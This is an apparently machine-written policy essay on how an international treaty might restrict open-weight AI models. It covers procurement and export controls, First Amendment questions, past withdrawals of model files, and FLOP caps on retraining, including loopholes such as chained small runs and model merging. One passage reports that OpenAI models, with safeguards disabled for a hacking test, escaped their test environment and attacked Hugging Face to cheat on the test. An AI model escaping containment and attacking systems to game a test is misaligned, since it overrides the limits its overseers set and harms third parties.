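A government could restrict company use even if it can't stop private downloads. In a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that banning China's open-source models outright is impossible, but that the administration could use procurement bans, which would bar federal agencies and the companies that serve them from using Chinese models. A supplier that lies about this has far more to lose than an anonymous downloader, because it risks losing its contracts and possibly being prosecuted for fraud.

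The main difficulty is finding out who uses which models. In an inquiry that began in April 2026, the two House committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. Their recommendations in November included sections on identifying which models are running and on building an American alternative. They compared the situation with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress eventually had to pay $5 billion to remove. A renamed derivative of Qwen is harder to identify than Huawei equipment on a carrier's towers because it looks like any other file.

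That month the administration was considering a much milder plan, which the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed, to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to AsiaOne, the officials hoped to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Disclosure would also be a sensible first stage for a treaty, since nobody can enforce a limit on company use without knowing where the models are.

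*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the US government had neither added Chinese open-weight developers to the Entity List over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. So the American debate can't show how a ban would work, but it does show how much resistance to expect, even when the proposed restrictions would affect only a competitor's models.

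### Two models that a government could switch off

The government had acted much faster against closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Access resumed on 1 July.

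One letter to one company had cut off customers worldwide. If the department had sent the same letter to Moonshot about K3 in August, and Moonshot had fully complied, other hosts could have kept offering the model and nobody would have lost their copy. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any enterprise could download and use across borders. Lawfare called this the market's reply. The timing was partly luck, since Z.ai must have started building the model before the order, but the advertising was well chosen because customers who have just lost a closed model have an obvious reason to want one that nobody can switch off. A treaty that made closed models unreliable while leaving open ones online would push people towards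 open weights, which it can't control.

Even this order had a shaky legal basis. Under the export rules, giving controlled "technology" or source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But Fable's users get answers and never see the weights, and recent regulations suggest that giving them this access doesn't release any technology, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A platform that distributes the actual weights to foreigners would fit the definition of an export much better, but published files have their own exemption.

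### Published files in American export law

American export controls generally don't apply to technology or software that is already public without restrictions on its further distribution. An MIT-licensed model such as GLM-5.3 fits this description. Moonshot's K3 fits less clearly, because a government lawyer could argue that its licence terms for large hosting businesses restrict distribution.

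The January 2025 rule on model weights also exempted open weights. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the closed weights it covered to any destination, and could not have sent them to the most restricted countries at all. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could have stored them, in data centres that met strict security standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal just before companies had to comply, so the weight controls were never tested in practice.

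The department can narrow the exemption for published files. Since 2020 it has required licences for certain ready-to-print gun files even when somebody has posted them online. It could write a similar exception for listed model weights, and Hugging Face would then need a licence to serve them to users abroad. Export law still wouldn't stop an American in Ohio from downloading K3 from a server in Virginia.

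Sanctions might also fail to cover weights, because the law that presidents normally use to impose them exempts "informational materials". Judges relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban the video app TikTok. It is unsettled whether a file of weights counts as informational material. A full hosting ban would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

### Are weights speech?

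Congress would have to respect the First Amendment's protection of free speech even if a ban on hosting weights carried out a treaty. The Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that the government can't use an international agreement to avoid the Constitution's limits.

The dispute over weights goes back to encryption software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department refused permission under the export rules. A federal appeals court ruled that the source code was speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew that opinion and the case ended in a settlement, but other courts have followed the opinion's reasoning.

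Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment doesn't generally protect the distribution of weights, because they mainly serve to instruct a machine. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert can't learn what billions of numbers mean without running the model or analysing it by computer. Rozenshtein borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's comparison to a padlock, which isn't speech even if handing it to someone is the best way to explain how it works.

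The opposite view, also in Lawfare, is that language models contain so much human expression that they have a claim to the strongest constitutional protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, that safety laws can generally survive but weights aren't wholly outside the First Amendment. Rozenshtein has the better argument about the file itself. His argument is weaker for people who can only use a model by downloading it, such as a researcher who needs to examine K3's weights, and he accepts that a restriction might violate their rights.

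Courts could uphold a ban even if weights are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech and still upheld an order against posting it. The Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025 is a closer match in one respect, because the law it upheld barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices relied mainly on the danger that China would collect data on Americans. A copy of K3 on an American company's own server need not send anything to Moonshot, so Congress would need a different justification, such as the risk of hacking or biological weapons.

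The government would also need evidence that the ban works. For laws that restrict speech only incidentally, courts usually ask whether the restriction serves an important interest without going much further than necessary. Hugging Face's lawyers would point to the file-sharing networks and ask what the ban had achieved. The government could defend a claim that the ban slows casual misuse, but its own experts would have trouble supporting a claim that it keeps K3 from terrorists.

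An order to stop distributing a file before any court has ruled could count as a prior restraint, which American courts treat with particular suspicion. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. The Court described suitable protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, and to stop a film it must go to court itself and prove its case.

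Such protections would be easy to add to the national laws that implement a treaty. A government that wanted K3 off Hugging Face would have to show a judge its test results within a fixed number of days. This would rule out a secret order based on classified evidence alone, and might make the thirty-day emergency suspension of an exempted model hard to use in the United States. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A law that covers a short list of tested models and names the companies it applies to has the best chance of surviving a court challenge.

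### The cost to researchers and defenders

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be "a big problem for doing research". Under a hosting ban, a laboratory could keep its copy of K3, but a student who started in 2029 couldn't lawfully get one, and other laboratories couldn't repeat the first laboratory's experiments unless they had saved the same version.

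Under a hosting ban, security teams could lose open-weight models that help them analyse attacks, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards on some of its models for a hacking test, and the models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Uren describes how Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, which meant sending them real attack commands. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, without having to send sensitive data outside the company.

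A ban on hosting alone would have let Hugging Face use a copy of GLM-5.2 it already had. But a hospital that had never downloaded the model would have no lawful way to get it after discovering a break-in.

Supporters of restrictions reply that equal access isn't enough for defenders. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that when both sides have the same model, attackers can do a great deal of damage before defenders finish patching, so defenders need earlier access to a better model. Anthropic and OpenAI already give selected security firms early access to stronger models. Amodei adds that biology may favour the attacker even more, because someone with a sufficiently capable model might weaponize a virus quickly, while a vaccine programme takes years.

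Mowshowitz's reply is convincing for large security firms, but it hardly applies to Hugging Face, which that July had access to better closed models but couldn't use them for the job. Before removing GLM-5.2 from the platforms, governments would have to make sure that ordinary victims of an attack could quickly get a closed model with the relevant safeguards lifted.

They could also keep a lawful source of the weights. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes blanket controls but suggests that developers might release high-risk models only to vetted researchers, with all the components they need. For existing weights, a treaty could let a few universities or national institutes store the listed models and supply them to approved laboratories and security teams. Some copies would leak, but because the weights are already public, this would do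 far less harm than the theft of a secret model. Approval could therefore be quick and fairly generous, with an emergency procedure for urgent cases like the hospital's on Sunday night.

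## What happened when widely copied files were withdrawn

The calculation that Kimi K3 would survive a hosting ban relied on guesses about how many people hold the file and how likely each is to share it. Past withdrawals are better evidence. In the best-documented cases involving AI models, copies were back online within days or had never gone offline. The effect on the number of users is much less clear because almost nobody measured it, and the most careful studies of that question are about pirated films.

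### Three withdrawals by Microsoft

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a language model they had made by fine-tuning an open model from Mistral. They deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours later. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, they said they had missed the toxicity test Microsoft requires before a release. Several people had saved the model by then, and they put it back on both sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The largest version takes up about 280 gigabytes, but its size apparently did little to delay them.

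Commercial hosts were just as quick to offer new models. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes how the company, which ran open models for customers, launched WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft withdrew it. Microsoft's decision put no obligation on anyone else, and OctoAI kept offering the model and published toxicity results itself.

Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that turns a script into natural-sounding speech, on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September. Microsoft (2025) explained on the project's page that people had used the tool in ways that didn't fit its stated purpose. The largest set of weights also disappeared from Hugging Face, but a user had uploaded a copy the day before. A mirror based on that copy, *vibevoice-models*, was still online in May 2026.

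Microsoft had published VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute a work, so it had no obvious legal claim against the mirrors. A volunteer project called vibevoice-community saved the deleted code and added tools for fine-tuning the model, so users could do more with VibeVoice after the withdrawal than before. According to the mirror's page, the copies still have two safeguards that Microsoft built into the released weights, an audible disclaimer and a hidden watermark. A determined user could probably remove them, but anyone who downloads the mirror gets them by default.

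The most recent case is Mage-Flow, an image model with 4 billion weights that Microsoft released on 22 July 2026, again under the MIT licence, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). About a week later the official Hugging Face pages were gone. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, a short digest, gives no reason but reports that other accounts still offered versions converted for ordinary computers. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* page, for example, offers the files repackaged for a popular image program.

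An unmodified copy is also online. In *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg says that the files are identical to Microsoft's and lists their fingerprints. But the line that should identify Microsoft's original version still contains an unfilled template placeholder, so users have to trust M-vdBerg or find someone else who saved the originals. A public register of fingerprints, made while the official page was up, would have let users check whether the files match. M-vdBerg also promises to delete the mirror if a rights holder asks. Mirrors on public platforms with cooperative owners would probably be the first removed under a treaty.

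### Copyright notices and a government order

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, the first language model in its Llama series, to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, and that users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta had never allowed redistribution, so it could invoke copyright.

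GitHub's published copy of the notice from Meta (2023), dated 20 March, shows that GitHub acted against a network of 403 repositories (project folders). The main one held a tool for downloading the weights. It is doubtful that copyright protects weights, since a computer calculates them, but platforms usually comply with such notices without waiting for a court to decide. The notices didn't stop the model from circulating. In June two US senators, writing for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), asked Meta how it was responding to LLaMA's "unrestrained availability".

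The leaked model probably did lose most of its users, but to a better model, Llama 2, which Meta published in July 2023 and which most companies could use commercially. After that, few people had reason to look for the leaked files, although they were still easy to find. A treaty that halted new training would prevent this kind of replacement, because nobody could publish a better open model than K3.

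Copyright notices can also remove too much. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code, but not the model weights, for its coding agent, Claude Code. The leak contained 512,000 lines of code, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026). Within hours, people had copied it to thousands of GitHub repositories. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that GitHub initially processed a takedown of about 8,100 repositories, but Anthropic then reduced it to one repository and 96 copies.

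According to the LLaMA notice, GitHub can disable an entire family of linked copies when the family has more than a hundred members and the complainant says that all or most of them infringe. A treaty order against "K3 and everything derived from it" would be just as quick to carry out on Hugging Face and could be just as indiscriminate, taking down harmless translation models along with those that help hackers.

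Removal also makes the remaining copies riskier for people who look for them. Trend Micro describes how criminals already using AI-themed bait to spread malware exploited the Claude Code leak. The risk of malware may put off some casual users, though an experienced attacker would know how to check a file.

In all these cases a company made the decision. The best-known government order concerns the American group Defense Distributed, which published files for a 3D-printed plastic pistol in early May 2013. Within days the State Department, citing arms export rules, ordered the group to take the files down, and it complied. Forbes reported at the time that people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days and that copies were on the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay. The order had no visible effect on the copies that already existed.

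### Civitai's 50,000 deleted models

The largest removal took place at Civitai, a site where people share image models. Many of its files are adapters that make a general model reproduce the face and body of a particular person, usually a woman and often for pornography she never agreed to. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found 33,804 such adapters there in January 2025, about 15% of the site's adapters. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found a similar number, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads in total, an average of more than 400 each.

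In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. It gave new laws in the United States and Europe as one reason, but it was also under pressure from the payment firms it relied on for income, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai had hinted at the change beforehand, and it gave uploaders a short period before deleting at least 50,000 models. Volunteers used this time to save as many as they could, coordinating on Discord.

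404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. The volunteers had given them names like "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would find nothing. Instead, people could enter a model's old name, old Civitai address or fingerprint on a separate website to get a link to the new copy. Someone had also written a program that uploaded models in batches.

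Hugging Face bans sexual content made without consent, and its executives had publicly condemned such deepfakes the year before Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, which notes their statements. But *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the deepfake models stayed up for almost five months despite repeated requests to remove them. A treaty would need removal deadlines and somebody to check that platforms met them, because a platform that agrees with a rule may still be slow to enforce it.

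The 5,000 models are about a tenth of those that Civitai deleted. The share that survived is surely higher, because the volunteers were still uploading and many copies must be on private disks. Even so, this is the one case in which many files may have become hard to get. Obscure models are the most likely to have vanished, since few people had saved them.

The famous cases give a slightly misleading picture of withdrawals in general, because journalists have nothing to report when a developer deletes a model that nobody had copied. But a treaty would target models like K3, which a great many people have downloaded, so the cases with surviving copies are the right comparison.

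| Files | Online before removal | Basis for removal | Copies afterwards | Evidence on later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | About two and a half weeks after the leak | Copyright | Still widely available in June 2023 | No count; Llama 2 replaced it |
| WizardLM-2 | A few hours | Developer's decision | Back on the same sites within days | No count; one host kept serving it |
| VibeVoice, largest version | 11 days | Developer's decision | Mirror online eight months later | No count; volunteers kept developing the code |
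| Civitai's models of real people | Up to two and a half years | Site policy, under pressure from payment firms | Over 5,000 of at least 50,000 found | No before-and-after count |
| Mage-Flow | About a week | Developer's decision, no reason known | Original and converted copies | Hugging Face doesn't track the mirror's downloads |

### Fewer users, even though copies remain

404 Media expected Civitai's ban to hamper the makers of such pornography "at least temporarily". This is plausible, because people who could once type in a name, look at sample pictures and click now had to know about the archive. But without a count of users or images before and after the ban, nobody can say how large the effect was or how long it lasted.

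Economists have measured this for films. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), Brett Danaher, Jonathan Hersh, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang studied three rounds of court orders that made British internet providers block pirate sites. The orders covered The Pirate Bay alone in 2012, 19 other sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. The economists had browsing records for a panel of internet users, and compared people who had relied on the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. In simplified form:

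effect = (change among users of the blocked sites) − (change among everyone else)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a popular new series on Netflix.

Blocking The Pirate Bay alone didn't increase the use of legal services. People went to other pirate sites or used software that hides their location. When the courts blocked 53 sites at once, piracy fell and the use of paid legal services rose by 7–12%. In an earlier version of the 2014 analysis, Danaher, Smith and Telang estimated that total piracy fell by 22% among the people affected. The films were still available to anyone willing to search a little longer.

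A German study suggests that such effects can fade quickly. In June 2011 the police shut down kino.to, then the country's most popular site for pirated films. Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert tracked its users through their browsing records in *Catch Me If You Can* (2018). An earlier version of the study found that the users' piracy fell by about 30% in the four weeks after the shutdown, while their use of legal services rose by only 2.5%. New sites soon replaced kino.to and piracy recovered. The market was also more fragmented, so the police would have had more sites to shut down the next time.

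The first lesson for a treaty is that removal has to cover all the main sources at about the same time. A single removal recently did little on Hugging Face. In early October 2026 the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 that somebody had stripped of its safeguards and openly advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found similar models still there a month later, some from the same uploader. In July the platform had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards, so anyone who missed the deleted one could choose another in a few minutes.

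The film piracy studies probably overstate what a treaty could achieve against attackers, though. Someone who watches pirated films has to come back for every new film, which gives a block repeated chances to work, while someone who wants K3 has to succeed only once. Film viewers also have a lawful substitute that is nearly as good, as does a company that uses K3 to answer customers' emails. A criminal who wants a model that never refuses has none and would keep looking.

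Kamachee and colleagues argue that imperfect obstacles are worthwhile even after one unguarded model is public, rejecting what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Their best evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models developed by Stability AI. The company filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022. Users could have trained the ability back in, but few did. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images made with each version and found 128 results for version 2 and more than 179,000 for version 1. They note that other differences between the versions may have contributed to the gap.

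The same numbers are evidence against an exemption. People who disliked the filtered version could keep using the unfiltered one, which was still online. If a treaty puts strict conditions on new models and leaves older ones on the main platforms, many people who want a model without safeguards will keep using the older ones. The conditions would work best if the easiest alternative were also hard to get, which would require governments to remove the worst existing derivatives from the platforms.

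### Would a very large model be different?

K3 takes up 1.6 terabytes, nearly six times as much as WizardLM-2 and vastly more than a Civitai adapter. Fewer people have room for it or a reason to keep it. But large models can still attract many downloads. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion weights, was downloaded 513,000 times in its first month, according to *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026). Many of those were surely repeat or partial downloads. If only one in a thousand left a complete copy that somebody kept, there would still be about 500 copies, and it took only one upload to create the surviving mirror of VibeVoice's largest version.

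Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 after a few hours, but people had already copied it. K3 has been public since July 2026, so if a treaty entered into force in June 2028, people would have had almost two years to save it. News coverage of the negotiations would also have given them far more warning than Civitai's users had.

K3 is expensive to run, so most people use it through a hosting company, and a treaty could reduce that use by banning hosting. Mage-Flow needs only about 20 gigabytes of memory, which one good graphics card can provide, so its users don't depend on anyone else once they have the file. If a law had forbidden OctoAI and its competitors to serve WizardLM-2, many of that model's users would have lost access even though the mirrors were still online. None of the withdrawals in the table included such a rule, so a treaty with one could probably reduce ordinary use of a very large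 model more than those withdrawals suggest.

Fewer open mirrors might also remain under a legal ban than remained in these cases. M-vdBerg and the volunteers behind VibeVoice's mirrors broke no law and work in public. If a ban made hosting illegal, some would stop, and others would move to file-sharing networks, where fewer people would find the files. Film piracy has persisted through decades of lawsuits, which suggests that a few would carry on regardless.

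The remaining users would mostly be those with their own hardware and a strong reason to run the model, such as a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group. Nothing in these cases suggests that a withdrawal affects such users.

Governments could at least avoid repeating the failure to measure a withdrawal's effects. Before ordering a removal, a treaty body could record how often people download the model from the main platforms, how many companies serve it, and how much traffic passes through marketplaces such as OpenRouter. After the removal, it could publish the same figures monthly, alongside those for a comparable model that stays online. The figures would not cover private use, but the body could use them to tell within a year whether the ban had reduced ordinary use or only moved it to another model or country.

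## Limiting the further training of existing weights

A treaty could leave every copy of Kimi K3 in place and limit how much further anyone may train it. For models that predate the agreement, the MIRI draft leaves further training of up to 10^22 FLOP unrestricted, requires approval up to 10^23 and bans anything larger. For new models, the ban begins at 10^24.

If older models had the same training allowance as new ones, companies would have a strong incentive to start from an old one. Nobody could lawfully repeat K3's training, which took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but a company could download the weights and train them with another 10^24 FLOP. The resulting model would probably outperform anything the company could lawfully train from scratch. The lower limit for older models reduces the permitted addition to 10^23 FLOP.

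MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives reasons for the 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP thresholds but doesn't derive the 10^23 limit for older models. It puts the cost of a 10^24 run at around $1 million, so a 10^23 run would cost roughly $100,000, and a 10^22 run, the largest allowed without restrictions, roughly $10,000. A university department could afford either of these smaller runs. Whether the limit is strict depends on what a developer can do with that much training.

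### How much text the limits cover

The standard estimate of 6 FLOP per active weight per token also gives the number of tokens that fit under a limit:

tokens = FLOP limit ÷ (6 × active weights)

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so training on each token takes 222 billion FLOP. A developer could train it on about 45 billion more tokens without approval, or 450 billion with approval. The limit for new models would allow 4.5 trillion, almost a third of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek originally used.

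| Model | Active weights | Tokens without approval (10^22) | Tokens with approval (10^23) | Tokens if the limit for new models applied (10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 208 billion | 2.1 trillion | 21 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 45 billion | 450 billion | 4.5 trillion |
| A 70-billion-weight model that uses every weight for each token | 70 billion | 24 billion | 240 billion | 2.4 trillion |
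| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 billion | 160 billion | 1.6 trillion |

These are large amounts of text. English Wikipedia has around 5 billion words, or perhaps 7 billion tokens, so even K3's free allowance would cover it twice. But the limit of 10^23 FLOP is only about 6% of the compute Alibaba used to originally train Qwen3-8B, 3% of what DeepSeek used for V3, and 0.5% of the estimate for K3. A fixed limit is therefore tightest for the largest models, which suits a treaty meant to keep the best models from getting much better.

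### Reasoning training might fit under the limit

A few percent of the original computation can still make a big difference if a developer uses it for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Generating the attempts takes about 2 FLOP per active weight per token, and learning from them takes another 6. At this total of 8 FLOP, the limit of 10^23 covers about 340 billion generated tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and 120 billion for K3. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, so generating the attempts presumably counts toward the limit.

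The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made from V3 in this way and released in January 2025. It roughly matched o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that R1's reasoning training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and 2 trillion generated tokens. That is again 8 FLOP per active weight per token. On that estimate, the training used six times the compute that the MIRI draft would allow.

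DeepSeek's own figures point to much less. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company ran 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and for about 80 hours to train R1. It spent another 5,000 chip-hours preparing example answers. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours. An H800 can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second, so the upper limit is

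147,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP

In practice, chips run far below their maximum speed, especially in reinforcement learning, where generating text leaves much of their capacity idle. Epoch AI assumes 5–20% of the maximum in its cost estimates. At those rates, all of DeepSeek's work on R1 took between 2.6 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. The figure would be higher if DeepSeek did part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on the chips, but R1 would probably have been at or under the limit.

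The MIRI draft's cap on post-training might not have stopped DeepSeek from making one of the largest improvements yet to an open-weight model. Inspectors could still have stopped the run, because the draft allows only approved techniques in runs of that size, and some of DeepSeek's were new.

The amount of reinforcement learning varied widely between two other models. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used between 1 and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which is at or just over the limit. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of what the draft allows without approval. Both models were first trained on worked solutions generated by other companies' reasoning models, which probably greatly reduced the reinforcement learning they needed. Under the MIRI draft, a company could use K3 to generate such solutions for a weaker model. Generating them would be inference,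 so only the training on them would count toward the limit.

How much a model gains also depends on how much of this training it has already had. Epoch AI reports that accuracy on mathematics problems rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation spent on reasoning training. If a model has already had R FLOP and somebody adds C,

gain ∝ log((R + C) ÷ R)

Another 10^23 FLOP of reasoning training multiplies the total by eleven for a model that has had only 10^22, but adds just 10% for one that has had 10^24, which would hardly be noticeable. The cap therefore leaves the most room for older models that never had much reasoning training, which are mostly not the ones governments would worry about.

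K3 also takes more compute to train per token. Repeating R1's programme on K3, with the same amount of text, would take between 7 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Moonshot might just have been able to do this lawfully, but the cap would have left it little compute for another round. The cap should considerably slow the improvement of the strongest models of 2026.

Companies could recover some of the lost improvement by using more inference. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, finds from OpenAI's published results that matching the gain from 100 times more inference typically takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If the same relationship holds at smaller scales, a company barred from doing 100 times more reinforcement learning can get a similar gain by generating 10 times as much text for each answer, which the MIRI draft permits. This makes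 every answer more expensive, so it would be worth doing for a difficult research problem but not for a hotel's chatbot.

### Ten weeks on 16 chips

Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. They estimate that 16 H100s running at half their maximum 8-bit speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. At the same rate, 10^23 would take 73 days, though they don't give this figure themselves.

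MIRI argues that a two-year training run would be unprecedentedly long and that somebody might notice it. Nobody would think a ten-week run unusual, so the rule on chips protects the lower limit on retraining old models much less well than the higher limit on building new ones. MIRI also concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

The 73-day estimate is optimistic for the cheat, though. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* reports that DeepSeek needed about 180,000 chip-hours to train V3 on each trillion tokens. At that speed, 16 chips would take about seven months to process the 450 billion tokens that fit under the limit. Reinforcement learning at 5–20% of the chips' maximum 16-bit speed would take between one and four years.

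Memory is another obstacle to a hidden run. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes in total, and K3's files take up 1.6 terabytes, so the model wouldn't load in the usual way. Retraining all of its weights would take several times as much memory. But an H200 is about as fast as an H100 and has nearly twice the memory, and training adapters takes much less memory than full retraining. K3's size makes a hidden run harder but doesn't rule it out. Qwen3-8B fits easily on sixteen H100s.

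A larger hidden cluster would be much faster. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. At the draft's rates, that cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in 12 days. A thousand H100-equivalents would need little more than a day, so inspectors who visited a week later might find nothing running.

### Many small runs

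A company may be able to get around the training limits in the MIRI draft without hiding anything, because Article IV sets them for each run and none of the fifteen articles explains whether successive runs add up. With 16 H100s, it could train one of K3's smaller rivals for a week, stop just short of 10^22 FLOP and start another run from the saved weights. Fifty such runs in a year would total 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the amount the draft bans in a single run, and the company would never have had to file a report. Engineers stop and resume training all the time, so there is no technical difference between 50 short runs and one long one with pauses.

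An inspector could argue that a planned series of runs counts as a single training run under Article II, or that it falls under Article VIII's restrictions on research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds. Either argument might work against a company that had written down a plan for 50 runs, but would be harder to make against one that decides each week to train a little more. MIRI accepts that counting FLOP still involves technical ambiguities and needs more work.

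The obvious repair is to count all training since the cut-off date:

running total = training in the new run + training in every earlier run that produced its starting weights

Under this rule, the company would need approval for its second run, and the eleventh would be illegal.

A running total is easy to keep inside one company but much harder among strangers. Suppose a student downloads a Qwen derivative that four people have trained in turn. None of them had to report anything, so she can't know how much of the allowance is left. Platforms could ask uploaders to declare a running total, and the treaty could ignore runs below, say, 10^20 FLOP. Somebody would have to do a hundred of those in sequence to gain a single free run, and most hobbyists could ignore the rule.

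Drafters would also have to decide which training runs count as part of a model's history. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that companies use most of their development computing on experiments and other work before the final run. Most experiments leave nothing in the finished weights, and counting them would penalize developers for careful testing. R1-Zero is a borderline case because R1 doesn't descend from R1-Zero's weights, but DeepSeek used some of R1-Zero's answers as training examples for R1. Counting by descent gives R1 about 41,000 chip-hours plus the preparation of examples, while including R1-Zero gives 147,000. Counting by descent is probably good enough, and it is easier to check because inspectors can compare weights.

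The treaty needs a sentence on merged models. Ten teams could each use 9 × 10^21 FLOP to train a copy of K3 on a different subject, then average the resulting weights. The merged model usually keeps some of what each team added, but rarely all of it. Averaging isn't training under Article II, and each team stayed within its allowance, so under the MIRI draft the merged model seems to count as having had little further training, even though the teams used 9 × 10^22 FLOP in total.

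The safest rule is to add up the training compute of all the parents, counting any shared ancestor only once. The merged K3 would then have a total of 9 × 10^22 FLOP. Whoever merged it would need approval before training it further, and could add only another 10^22 FLOP. Drafters could also require approval for the merge itself, but a merge takes minutes on an ordinary server, and inspectors would usually learn of it only if somebody published the result.

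A company could also avoid the lower limit by having K3 write a large amount of text and training a new model on it from scratch, with the full 10^24 FLOP. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is enough for 21 trillion tokens. The new model would be much smaller than K3 and probably weaker overall, but it might be better than any model made by lawfully retraining Qwen3-8B. Above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would see the training data and could refuse to allow the training, so the treaty should specify whether text written by older models is permitted.

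### What happens when methods improve

A fixed number of FLOP is a fixed limit on capability only if training methods stop improving. At the estimated efficiency gain of threefold a year that Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the cap after t years would be worth as much as a run today of

10^23 × 3^t FLOP

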